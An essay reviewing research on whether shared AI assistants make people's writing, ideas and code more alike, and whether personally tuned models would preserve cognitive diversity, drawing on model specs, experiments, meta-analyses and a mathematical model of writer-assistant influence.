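Thinking Machines doubts that companies with shared models would want to preserve differences between their users. It argues that a lab with one model for all its customers gains by absorbing what makes each of them distinct, while a company that sells customisation gains when its customers keep their advantages. The argument is persuasive when a lab trains on its customers' conversations. But a company that sells a model with memory also has reason to keep its users distinct, because the better it knows each of them, the harder it is for them to leave.

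### Rules that anyone can read

Developers can publish the rules they use to train shared models. OpenAI says it published its Model Spec so that people who dislike a response can tell whether it was a bug or deliberate. In a 2025 essay, the company cites a rule telling ChatGPT to "assume an objective point of view", which it adopted to make the model as politically unbiased as possible by default.

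OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, announced a version organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The most relevant to cognitive diversity is human agency, which according to Newsroom America means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The new version also explains how models should use past conversations and memories to judge what a user wants, and it drops much of the earlier guidance on style. Fewer style rules could give models more room to adapt to their users, though a model may keep a habit after its developer deletes the rule behind it.

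Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, deals more directly with the effect of one model speaking to very many people. It warns that if Claude nudged users towards its own views or weakened their independence of thought, it could affect society far more than any one person could. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to give balanced information on contested questions, generally keep its opinions on divisive political issues to itself, and help people reason well by their own standards. The constitution also notes that copies of a model have the same weights, so their choices are correlated and their mistakes compound. It tells Claude to be wary of reducing the world's diversity.

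So Anthropic agrees with much of what advocates of personal models say about the problem, and proposes restraint as the solution. But restraint covers only what the model deliberately promotes. If ten million people ask Claude for a business plan and it suggests similar structures to all of them, their plans may become more alike even if Claude never shares a political opinion.

When a company publishes the rules for a shared model, outsiders can object to them. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found most of the line edits to OpenAI's document to be improvements, but complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so fail to show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. One critic's work on a shared model's rules can inform everybody who uses it. Nobody could review a million private models this way, and most of them would have no written rules.

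The public can also react to what a shared model does. After Grok praised Hitler in 2025, members of Congress from both parties wrote a letter about the episode, and the Anti-Defamation League, which fights antisemitism, criticised it. Similar behaviour in a private model might go unnoticed, which raises problems of monitoring and legal duty.

Yet people who object to how a shared model behaves don't get to decide it. Mowshowitz can criticise the Model Spec, but OpenAI writes it. O'Reilly recounts how early testers of Grok found it left of centre, and how Elon Musk said his company would shift its politics. Over the next few updates, its answers came to match Musk's posts. Everyone could see the change, but that didn't prevent it. Users could switch to a competitor, but those who stayed got the model's new politics.

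Barak works on AI safety for a company that writes such rules, but he would not rely on good rules either. He thinks developers should train guardrails into their models, but that a model's good personality "is never a substitute for our democratic process". He credits the survival of the United States to checks and balances rather than to saintly presidents, and he wants no single party, including an AI, to have a monopoly on intelligence. A handful of competing labs would only partly satisfy him, because he also fears that the few parties able to afford the largest systems will capture all the value those systems create.

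### Something in common to argue about

People who disagree still need something in common to argue about. Suppose two neighbours disagree about a four-hundred-page application to build a block of flats. If both ask the same assistant what the application contains, they can start from the same summary and argue about whether to allow the building. If each asks a model trained to reflect its owner's views, the summaries may differ on basic facts, such as the building's height, which the neighbours would have to settle first.

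The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar argument about the early internet in *Republic.com* (2001). He feared that personalised news would show people only the topics and opinions they had chosen. He thought a democracy needs its citizens to share some experiences and to come across things they did not choose. Newspapers and broadcasters used to provide both, and a widely used assistant might do so now.

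This argument is hard to reconcile with the case for personalisation. If OpenAI succeeds in making ChatGPT respond very differently to different people, the neighbours will not get the same summary from it. A company could personalise advice and tone while keeping factual answers uniform, but summarising four hundred pages requires judging what is important, which depends partly on values.

Advocates of personal models can also reply that the common reference point should be the planning application, and that reliable public documents matter more for this purpose than a shared model. Two models with different outlooks could both cite page 212 for the height of the building, and their owners could check it. If both neighbours rely on the same summary from a shared model, an error in it will mislead them both, and neither will have a reason to check the application.

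### Between one model and billions

The most common compromise between one model for everybody and one for each person is a shared base model that is tuned locally. Thinking Machines itself offers this with Inkling. This approach spreads the cost of the base model and lets a hospital or a newspaper tune its own version, but the base model's developer keeps some influence over every version.

In 2024, Feng and colleagues proposed another design, Modular Pluralism, which supplements one large model with smaller models, each trained for a different community. Each community model comments on the user's question, and the large model combines the comments into one answer. If the system serves a group badly, developers can add a model for that group without retraining the others. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) calls the approach a significant advance. The design's weak point is the combining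 step, because users never see what the large model leaves out.

Communities and public bodies could also own models. In 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released one called Apertus, with open weights and publicly documented training data. Public ownership removes a company's commercial motives and gives citizens a claim to a say in how the model behaves. It does not by itself create variety, since a national model has the same weights for everyone. It also gives the government the control that Thinking Machines fears somebody will seize.

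O'Reilly sees national models as a cultural project as well as an economic one, because people all over the world don't want one AI with one set of values. But he warns that groups which define themselves against their rivals can drift into conflict. He borrows this idea from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who called the process schismogenesis and thought that societies survive it only if something periodically releases the tension. O'Reilly suggests that common technical standards or open-source models might do this for AI.

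Leibo and colleagues (2025) give the fullest theory of such an arrangement. They expect moral disagreement to last, and they reject the assumption, which they find beneath much work on alignment, that rational people would agree on a single ethics if they talked for long enough. They compare a society to a "polychrome quilt", in which very different pieces of cloth hold together because somebody has stitched their edges. They think AI should help communities with different norms live side by side without having to settle who is right.

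They propose four principles. An AI system should take account of its context, since a joke that suits a comedy club may not suit a funeral. Communities should be able to customise it to their own norms. It should keep adapting as those norms change. And many overlapping bodies should govern it, so that no single authority decides for everyone. None of this requires separate weights for each person. One base model could serve all these communities if its developer gave each enough control.

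Gwern, though, would still think a community is too large a group to share one model. A religious community might tune its model to its own teaching, and a doubting teenager in that community would then get the community's answers from every assistant within reach. Either a worldwide shared model or a personal one might serve that teenager better. Community models protect differences between communities, but they protect differences within a community only if its members can also use a model that the community does not control.

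## Whether shared models make people more alike

Building a model for every community or person would do little for diversity if people who share one assistant stay as different as they were before. In studies of tasks from writing stories to programming, people with AI help usually produce somewhat more similar work. It is much less certain that they also come to think alike.

### Stories and lists of ideas

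Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. They chose at random who would work alone, who could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and who could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing that some of the writers could use AI.

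Stories by writers who could ask for five AI ideas got ratings 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than unaided stories. Usefulness covered how well the story suited its readers and how likely a publisher was to develop it into a book. But the aided stories were also more alike. Doshi and Hauser measured how close each story's embedding was to the average of the others in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Offering writers one AI idea raised this score by 0.87 points, and offering five raised it by 0.72. The scores of the unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points, so these increases equal 11% and 9% of that range.

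An embedding reflects both plot and wording, so the score can't show which converged. The plots probably converged at least partly, because the stories of writers with access to AI were also about 5% more similar to GPT-4's suggestions. The experiment did not test beliefs. Each person wrote only one story, so it also could not show whether the effect lasts.

Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, compared ChatGPT with a pack of cards by Brian Eno and Peter Schmidt, printed with cryptic advice such as "Turn it upside down". The 33 people in the final analysis used each aid in turn, with eight minutes for each problem. The problems included how to make a stuffed toy more fun to play with and what would happen if gravity suddenly became very weak.

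People listed about 15% more ideas with ChatGPT than with the cards, and each person's list was about as varied. But different people's lists had more in common. On average, an idea lay 0.24 from the centre of the whole group's ideas with ChatGPT and 0.28 with the cards. As in the school fundraiser, each person gained ideas while the group lost variety. Anderson and colleagues suggest that people notice when their own list becomes repetitive and add something different, but cannot see what ChatGPT has suggested to others.

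The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.038), and the sample was small. The researchers also didn't detect a drop in the number of ideas that only one person had. ChatGPT may have added common ideas to people's lists without removing many of the rare ones.

An earlier experiment suggests that sharing a model isn't enough to cause convergence. According to Anderson and colleagues, Padmakumar and He had people write short argumentative essays with either the original GPT-3 or InstructGPT, a version OpenAI had post-trained to follow instructions. Only InstructGPT made the essays more alike, in both wording and content. The GPT-3 users also shared one set of weights, so this result supports Gwern's suspicion that much of the sameness comes from post-training.

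*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (2026), by de Rooij and Biskjaer, pooled 61 effects from 19 studies and found a small but statistically significant fall in variety when people used AI. A conference paper on the same analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous*, puts the average effect at d = 0.334, about a third of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random score from the AI group would show more similarity than a random score from the unaided group about 59 times in 100, compared with 50 if AI made no difference.

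Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that AI made people's work more alike, and that this effect was strongest when they had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport. A smaller set of studies also found the effect outside the laboratory by comparing essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common.

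De Rooij and Biskjaer's evidence is better than much of what people cite because they included only comparisons of people using AI with people working alone. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) points out that many studies instead compare text written entirely by AI with text written entirely by people, which shows little about people who write with AI. But De Rooij and Biskjaer could pool only what others had tested, and *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) notes that existing studies cover a small number of fixed combinations of AI, task and users.

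### One model with varied instructions

Changing the AI's prompts can remove the effect. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extends Doshi and Hauser's experiment with story ideas from ten AI personas created through prompts. Writers who received these ideas produced stories as varied as those of people working alone. There was some evidence that stories became even more varied when each writer saw only one idea.

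This is some evidence against the view of geohot and Thinking Machines, who doubt that prompts can make a model differ in ways that matter. At least for story plots, prompts supplied enough variety to prevent convergence. But the researchers made sure writers saw ideas from different personas, whereas most people who open a chatbot get its default one. A company could vary the persona between users without training new weights, though a randomly chosen persona would have no connection to the user's outlook.

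AI can also make a group more varied when it takes part alongside people. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) followed stories over repeated rounds in networks of people, of AI, and of both. The AI-only networks began with the most varied stories but steadily lost variety. The mixed networks began at about the same level as the human ones and finished with the most varied stories. But this result includes the stories written by AI, so the people in a mixed network could become more alike while the stories as a whole became more varied.

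### After the AI is gone

If people become more alike only while they are using AI, the loss of variety is easier to reverse. In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) gave 61 students two creative tasks a day for a week. The students had three minutes to list unusual uses for an everyday object, such as a brick, and they also proposed new features for a product. About half used ChatGPT from the second day to the sixth, and nobody used it on the first or seventh day. At a follow-up on day 30, all the students listed uses for a sponge without AI.

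The ChatGPT group did better than the others while they had ChatGPT, but lost most of that advantage on the seventh day. Their answers also became more alike, and still were on day 30. Between the first day and day 30, average similarity rose from 0.35 to 0.39 in the ChatGPT group and fell from 0.36 to 0.33 in the other.

The result is suggestive, but it rests on few people. The 31 students in the ChatGPT group make 465 pairs, but each student appears in 30 of them, so a few students with similar answers could noticeably raise the average similarity. Liu and colleagues also write that the groups were equally creative on day 30, but in one of their tables the former ChatGPT users scored significantly higher on novelty. Even if the finding about similarity is right, it may be narrow, because five days of seeing ChatGPT's answers could teach students what a good answer to this kind of puzzle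 looks like without changing how they think about anything else.

De Rooij and Biskjaer pooled the few studies that gave people new tasks after they had used AI, and found a similar effect. According to Dolan, they call the evidence preliminary.

Thinking alone before using AI may also help people stay original. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) cites two studies in which people who did this kept more original ideas. In Anderson and colleagues' study, about two-thirds of participants started with their own ideas, but their lists were no more distinctive than those of the other participants. Participants chose how to start, though, so other differences between the two groups may have hidden an effect. If the benefit is real, people could protect much of their originality by thinking alone first, whether they used a shared model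 or their own.

### Beliefs and culture

Sourati and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and others that tested people's opinions, which tasks like listing uses for a sponge reveal little about. The researchers had people write with a model designed to push their text in a positive or negative direction. The writers adopted the model's slant, and their opinions in a later survey had also moved towards it.

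A shared model can influence what people believe, at least soon after they use it, but this does not always make them more alike. If a slanted model moved everyone five points in the same direction on a hundred-point scale, their opinions would differ as much as before. People would converge only if those furthest from the model's position moved the most. The researchers slanted their model on purpose, while Anthropic and OpenAI want theirs to stay neutral on divisive political questions. The experiment therefore gives more support to Thinking Machines' fear of somebody seizing control of a shared model than to the fear that ordinary use will make opinions uniform.

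Sourati and colleagues also report a study by Agarwal and others in which people in India and the United States wrote about cultural topics such as food. With AI suggestions, the Indian writers' essays became more like the American ones and lost details such as local rituals. This is clearer evidence of convergence because it shows which group moved toward the other. But it is still evidence about what people wrote, and a writer who leaves out a ritual may care about it as much as before.

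Sourati and colleagues ran no new experiment for their March 2026 paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. Grimmett, in *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, calls it an opinion paper. It covers many more studies of language than of beliefs, and Sourati and colleagues write that nobody has tracked how people's memory and reasoning change over years of relying on AI. Some of their earlier work found that writing style had become more uniform on Reddit and in scientific writing, but one would expect a writing assistant to change style first.

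### Code that looks alike

Wording and ideas are hard to separate in an essay. They are easier to separate in computer code, because two programs can use the same method with different variable names, or the same names with different methods. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) examined 61,565 programs, dating from 2019 to mid-2026, that people had submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a site where contestants compete to solve the same machine-learning problem.

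Burtch's simplest example is the random seed, a number that programmers set so that others can reproduce a program's random choices. Almost any number works, but many programmers already chose 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. The share using 42 grew by about 0.3 percentage points a month before ChatGPT appeared, and by a further 0.9 points a month afterwards. By May 2026, 92% of submissions that set a seed used 42.

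He then compared the programs' syntax by counting which words and symbols, and which pairs of them, occurred in each. He compared their approaches using an embedding model built to find programs that do similar things. He tested both measures on artificial programs that combined five methods with five naming styles. The syntax measure grouped these programs by naming style and the approach measure grouped them by method, as he intended.

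Burtch also calculated an "effective rank", which is roughly the number of independent ways in which the programs differ. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the total variation that lie along each independent direction, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

Effective rank distinguishes the two groups of essays on a car ban that had the same average similarity. The group with two opposing camps has an effective rank of 1 because the camps differ in only one way, while the group of ten equally dissimilar essays has an effective rank of 9.

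The effective rank of syntax was about 33 when ChatGPT appeared, and each month after that it fell a further 0.16 below its earlier trend. The effective rank of approaches was about 25, and its trend did not change significantly. Burtch concludes that contestants increasingly write their solutions in the same way but still solve the problems differently. He found the same pattern in average distance among contestants who had been competing since before ChatGPT, so an influx of beginners doesn't explain it.

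The average distances are weaker support for his view. The monthly trend changed by −0.0017 for syntax and −0.0007 for approaches. The change for approaches is not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.0021 to 0.0006, so approaches may have converged as fast as syntax. Contests with more signs of AI use also had significantly more similar approaches, though the link was about half as strong as for syntax. Together, these results fit a small convergence in approaches better than no convergence.

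Burtch argues that people stay different in the choices they make themselves and become alike in those they leave to the AI. A Kaggle contestant may tell an assistant which algorithm to use but not how to load the data. The code did converge most in routine matters such as variable names, data loading and plotting, while the choice of machine-learning functions stayed varied. Kaggle also rewards contestants for beating one another, so Burtch expects more convergence in routine programming, where nobody gains by being different.

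*Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), another study of programmers, fits this explanation. People with AI help produced more similar solutions to algorithm problems, even when the researchers compared only correct solutions. They found about as many different strategies as unaided programmers, but more of them used the most popular few. The researchers found no such effect when people designed a whole system. This may be because a programmer can give the assistant an entire algorithm problem, while designing a system involves more decisions that the assistant can't make alone.

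If people handed whole projects to an AI, the variety of their work would depend on the variety of the AI's. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents, twenty times each, whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. 73 teams of human researchers had already tried to answer this question with the same data. In each attempt, an agent could fit many statistical models, for example with different countries or measures of immigration.

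Running one set of weights repeatedly does not always lead to a single method. Codex, OpenAI's agent, fitted an average of 18 models per attempt, close to the 16 in a random sample of twenty human teams. Anthropic's Claude Code fitted 53. No model from either agent exactly matched one from a human team, though both agents' estimates were mostly close to the human ones.

However, the number of models measures variety within each attempt, and twenty attempts that each try fifty models could still be much alike. The agents' attempts were very similar in some ways. Codex used ordinary linear regression in 95% of its attempts and almost never used logistic regression, a common alternative for yes-or-no outcomes. Every attempt by either agent planned at least twelve models, but only 40% of the human teams did. When the task was to combine several survey questions into one scale, both agents differed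 from the human teams in the same direction, probably because they chose a more uniform set of questions. The agents also worked without people, so the study cannot show whether researchers who use them become more alike.

### Skills

People can also become more alike because the weakest improve. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied this among customer-support workers in *Generative AI at Work* (2025). *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation*, a review, reports that AI support improved these workers' productivity, speed and quality of work, and that the less skilled and less experienced benefited most.

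A shared assistant can make workers more alike by spreading the best workers' practices. One trained on many customer conversations can suggest to a newcomer the question an experienced colleague would ask. Suppose the weakest worker in an office solves two problems an hour and the strongest solves four. If the assistant raises the weakest to three and leaves the strongest at four, the gap halves without anyone's performance falling.

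A model trained only on the newcomer's conversations could not help in this way, because it would learn the newcomer's mistakes. It would also need to learn from other people, through its base model or through data that colleagues agreed to share.

In the story experiment, AI ideas made the stories more alike in quality as well as content. Doshi and Hauser first gave the writers a short creativity test. When writers could ask for five AI ideas, the stories by those with low scores became 10.7% more novel, while those with the highest scores gained almost nothing. This brought the weaker writers' stories up to the level of the stronger ones.

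The same combination appeared in chess. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes research by Riedl and Bogert on 52,000 players who used AI to analyse games. Feedback from the AI improved their play, but their opening moves became more alike. Some of the lost variety may have been bad openings, which few players would want to keep.

People can perform better with AI without learning from it. The students in Liu and colleagues' experiment lost most of their advantage when they could no longer use ChatGPT. Chess players, by contrast, are forbidden to consult a computer during a game, so any benefit from studying its advice has to come from what they remember. If support workers rely on suggestions without learning from them, the old differences in skill could return as soon as the assistant stops working.

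### A mathematical comparison of shared and personal assistants

None of these experiments gave some people a shared assistant and others an assistant trained on their own writing. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) compares the two with mathematics and computer simulations.

In a simple model, each writer's style is a point on a line, and a shared assistant moves everyone 40% of the way to the average. A writer who was 10 units from the average is now 6 units away. Every distance shrinks to 60% of its original value, and the variance, which depends on squared distances, shrinks to 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%.

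A half-personalised assistant aims for a style halfway between the writer's own and the average. For the same writer, that target is 5 units from the average. Moving 40% of the way to it takes the writer from 10 units away from the average to 8, and the variance falls to 64% of its original value. A fully personalised assistant aims for the writer's existing style, so the writer doesn't move and the variance stays the same.

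Thejaswi and colleagues differ from this example by letting writers and assistants influence each other many times. They also assume that each writer has a preferred style that never changes. At every step, the writer moves towards a mixture:

target = (1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × assistant's style

Here λ (lambda) is the strength of the pull towards the assistant. A second number, ρ (rho), measures how personal the assistant is. At ρ = 0 it learns from everybody's writing, and at ρ = 1 it learns only from its owner's. If λ is the same for everyone, the differences between writers eventually settle at a fixed share of the differences between their preferred styles:

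shared assistant: 1 − λ

personalised assistant: (1 − λ) / (1 − ρλ)

Squaring these shares gives the variance that remains. With λ = 0.4, the results are:

| Assistant | Variance left after one step in the simple example | Variance left in the long run in the paper's model |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 36% | 36% |
| Half personalised | 64% | 56% |
| Fully personalised | 100% | 100% |

The half-personalised assistant preserves less difference in the long run because it learns from its owner's current writing, which it has already influenced. If a writer's preferred style is 10 units from the average, the writer settles at 7.5 units and the assistant at half that, 3.75. Both stay there because 60% of 10 plus 40% of 3.75 is 7.5. The variance is then 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, of its original value.

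With the shared assistant, the two columns agree only because the writers the paper describes keep returning to their preferred styles. If the simple example were repeated without that preference, the variance would fall from 36% to 13%, then to 5%, and eventually to almost nothing. Thejaswi and colleagues prove a similar result for writers who all adapt to the same fixed target. The amount of variety that remains with a shared assistant therefore depends heavily on whether people keep their own tastes, and the paper assumes they do without testing it.

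They also find that if a shared model influences all its users equally, retraining it on their writing changes the point they converge on but not how far apart they end up. In simulations with 100 writers, the final variety rose steadily with personalisation and was about three times as high at ρ = 1 as at ρ = 0. The writers and their habits were invented, so this figure does not predict how much variety would remain among real writers.

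Thejaswi and colleagues model only language. They represent a writer's style by how often features such as particular words and sentence structures occur, and they say they are not studying convergence in ideas or reasoning. If Burtch is right that wording can converge while approaches stay different, a result about style can't be assumed to hold for cognitive diversity.

The comparison also assumes that people rely equally on both kinds of assistant, but they might rely more on one that sounds like them. If λ is 0.4 for a shared assistant and 0.8 for a half-personalised one, the shared assistant leaves 36% of the variance and the half-personalised one only 11%. Only a fully personalised assistant avoids this problem, because it preserves all the variance at any λ below 1.

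Even then, personalisation in Thejaswi and colleagues' mathematical model does not require separate weights. They describe an assistant by the text it produces, so a shared AI model that imitated each user well from a prompt would count as fully personalised. Their mathematics supports assistants that write like their owners, whether through a prompt or an adapter.

The result for a fully personalised assistant also depends on constant retraining. All the assistants start with the same style, and repeated updates gradually replace it until each assistant writes exactly as its owner prefers. The home computer geohot imagines is similar, since it never stops learning. But an adapter trained once on top of a fixed base model may always keep some of the base model's style. If half of every assistant's style came permanently from the same base and the other half entirely from its owner, the writers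 would keep only 56% of their variance at λ = 0.4.

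## Whether privately tuned models would really differ

Personal models would do little for cognitive diversity if they all gave the same advice. Each would begin as a copy of a base model, and Thejaswi and colleagues show mathematically that much of the benefit disappears if the base model's style remains after tuning. How much personal models would differ therefore depends on how similar the base models are and how much one person's data can change them.

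### How alike today's models are

Rival companies train their models' weights separately. If that were enough to produce different ideas, the models should already differ widely. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 26,070 questions with no single right answer from real chatbot conversations, including requests for stories, slogans and advice. They chose 100 of these questions and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times, at settings that make word choice fairly random. Their main results cover 25 of the models.

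Each model mostly gave similar answers when asked the same question repeatedly. For 79% of model and question combinations, the 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated questions. A word-selection method designed to increase variety helped only a little, and 61% of answer pairs still scored above 0.8.

Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarity scores between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81. Both wrote "sleek, without compromising" and "with bold, eye-catching" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. The 50 most similar answers to a question came from about eight different models on average. In the best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked for a metaphor about time, and most answers compared it to a river.

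Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to unrelated questions are a poor comparison, because any two texts about the same subject will score as fairly similar. They instead compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same question, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. The 61% that Jiang and colleagues found is still two to three times as high, so some of the sameness is real, but less than the original comparison suggests.

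Nobody knows how people would score on the same questions. Jiang and colleagues did not collect human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but suspected that AI had written most of them. Models that compare time to a river may just reflect what people write, since the river is among the oldest metaphors for time.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the answers didn't form the two groups that Jiang and colleagues had described, one about rivers and one about weavers. In the original data from 43 of the models, 90% of the answers mentioned a river and 3% mentioned weaving. The models therefore look no more varied than Jiang and colleagues' description suggested. But time also drew some of the least varied answers of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so this example exaggerates how similar the models' answers are in general.

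The choice of comparison matters just as much when questions do have right answers. Suppose two models each get 80% of exam questions right. If their results were unrelated, both would be right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, so they would agree on 68%. Now suppose that both models always get the easy half of the questions right, and that each gets 60% of the hard half right, with unrelated results on those. Each still scores 80%, but they agree on all the easy questions and 52% of the hard ones, or 76% overall. The extra eight points come entirely from the mixture of easy and hard questions.

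In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) corrected for question difficulty in results from 72 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. Much of the excess agreement that earlier researchers reported disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of what makes questions hard can explain any amount of agreement.

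The result also depends on which models a researcher includes. When Jo and colleagues looked only at OpenAI's models, they seemed unrelated, because a question that all of them got wrong just looked hard. Similarities showed up once the researchers added other companies' models, some of which did well where OpenAI's did badly. A test of personal models could go wrong in the same way if it included only models tuned from one base, because questions they all got wrong due to an inherited weakness would just look hard.

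### Where the sameness comes from

Jiang and colleagues do not settle on a cause. The possibilities they mention are the text that models first learn from, post-training, and training one model on another's output. Each would pose a different problem for a personal model.

According to a research review in *Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026), many studies attribute the lack of variety in models' answers to post-training. The paper also tested this on eight families of open-weight models by asking for the best way to deal with climate change in 64 different wordings. The base models gave the most varied answers, post-trained models gave less varied ones, and large post-trained models gave the least varied.

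The answers narrowed toward technical solutions. One base model's answer to climate change was a social transformation that treated it as a matter of justice, while the post-trained version's answer was renewable energy and carbon capture. Across the families, the odds that an answer mentioned renewable energy were about 45 times higher for the large post-trained models than for the small base ones. If 10% of the small base models' answers mentioned it, about 83% of the large post-trained models' answers would. Alternative economic systems almost vanished from the answers. Peter and colleagues found a similar narrowing when they asked about poverty and homelessness.

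If post-training is the main cause, an owner can avoid much of the sameness by tuning a base model that has not been through it, as Gwern proposes. Peter and colleagues offer some support for tuning in general. They found that ClimateGPT, a model tuned to answer questions about climate, gave more varied answers than the general assistants, though it also neglected some topics. But this is only one model, and it was tuned on a subject, so it is weak evidence about tuning on a person.

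In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) followed four open models through post-training and found that the answers were already very similar after the first stage, in which a model learns from examples of instructions and good responses. The later stages, which reward a model for preferred or correct answers, made them only slightly more similar. The questions that drew the most uniform answers were also nearly the same at every stage.

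They then looked for the same habits in base models, which have had no post-training. When they gave a base model the words "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", it compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, as an assistant might, the answers converged, and the Llama 3.1 base model compared time to a river in 87% of its answers.

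The two papers' findings are more compatible than their conclusions. A base model can continue a text in the manner of many different authors, so its ordinary output is varied. Post-training makes it answer as one kind of author, a helpful assistant. Peter and colleagues measured the resulting loss of variety, and Fortier and colleagues found that the ideas the assistant gives most often already exist in the base model. Starting from a base model would then help only if the tuning made it write like its owner, because tuning it to be an assistant again might bring those ideas back.

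Fortier and colleagues also tested how easily tuning can add a new idea. They trained adapters for Llama 3.1 on about a thousand examples, including one new metaphor for each of five topics. If the metaphor used an image the model already favoured, that single example was enough to make the image dominate, appearing in 48% to 92% of answers. If it used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in at most 12%. A very strange metaphor, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect, and the tuned model still wrote about a river when given the exact request paired with the sandwich in training.

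This weakens the case for personal models, because tuning is least likely to pick up an owner's most unusual ideas. But the model did learn the sandwich metaphor when the researchers repeated the example five to seven times. A model might therefore pick up an odd theory that its owner has argued for in dozens of emails, but it would probably miss an idea the owner mentioned once. The experiment covered only metaphors and tuned only one fairly small model, and repeating one sentence word for word differs from making the same point in many emails.

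The choice of base model also matters. With the same helpful opening, Llama compared time to a river, while the base models OLMo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief. All three compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. If owners built on different base models, their models would vary somewhat even before anyone trained them on personal data, but only where the base models differ.

Base models may become more alike as developers train them on one another's output. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* reports that Thinking Machines built Inkling from scratch but used data from other open models in the final phase of training, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Thinking Machines' complaint about labs that train each new model on the output of the last one therefore partly applies to Inkling. If a baker in Lyon tuned Inkling and a teacher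 in Ohio tuned Kimi, their models might share habits that neither owner had put there.

### What a personal adapter adds to a prompt

The most common test of personalisation is LaMP, a set of tasks in which a model predicts what a particular person wrote or chose. For example, it might guess which tag someone gave a film or write a headline in a particular journalist's style. The simplest approach is retrieval, which adds the person's most relevant past examples to the prompt. In 2024, Tan and colleagues introduced OPPU, which instead trains a separate adapter on each person's history.

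In *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026) compared these methods with their own, which trains only eight numbers for each person. All the methods in the table use the seven-billion-weight version of Llama 2, a model from 2023. For headlines, titles and tweets, the score measures how many words the model's text shares with what the person wrote.

| Task | No personal data | Retrieval | Private adapter | Eight numbers |
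|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging films (correct) | 47.0% | 55.2% | 61.9% | 64.5% |
| Sorting news articles (correct) | 78.3% | 81.7% | 80.1% | 82.2% |
| Predicting product ratings (average error, lower is better) | 0.221 | 0.216 | 0.181 | 0.152 |
| Writing headlines (word overlap) | 0.186 | 0.198 | 0.216 | 0.222 |
| Writing titles of papers (word overlap) | 0.477 | 0.504 | 0.535 | 0.564 |
| Rewording tweets (word overlap) | 0.520 | 0.561 | 0.564 | 0.594 |

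Private adapters beat retrieval on five of the six tasks, though barely on tweets, and did worse on news articles. This partly supports geohot and Thinking Machines, since training on a person's history often captured something that a few retrieved examples did not. The clearest gain was in tagging films, where people's own habits presumably matter most. But most of the gains were modest, and none of the tasks measured how someone weighs a difficult decision.

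Part of the adapters' advantage may come from using a small model. Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026) note in *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* that putting examples in a prompt works well with large models but does worse than fine-tuning with models of roughly two to ten billion weights. The Llama 2 result is therefore better evidence about a personal model on a phone than about whether someone should leave a leading shared model for a tuned one.

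The two methods are also hard to separate in work by Augenstein and colleagues. Phones have too little memory to train an adapter for the language models they can run, so the team built a second network that reads examples of a person's writing and produces a finished adapter in one step. During development, they trained this network to match the answers of a model that had the same examples in its prompt. They report that it worked at least as well as both ordinary adapters and prompts. In this design, the personal information comes from examples that could have gone into the prompt, and putting it in the weights mainly saves time and prompt space.

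Sui and colleagues found that different people's private adapters change a model in many of the same directions. From one group of users' adapters, they identified the 32 directions, out of about 4,000 possible ones, in which the adapters most often changed the model. Those 32 accounted for between 54% and 68% of the changes in other people's adapters, while 32 random directions would have accounted for less than 1%. People can still differ along a shared direction, as when one journalist's adapter makes headlines shorter and another's makes them longer. But a fairly small number of directions can describe much of the variation between people, at least on these tasks.

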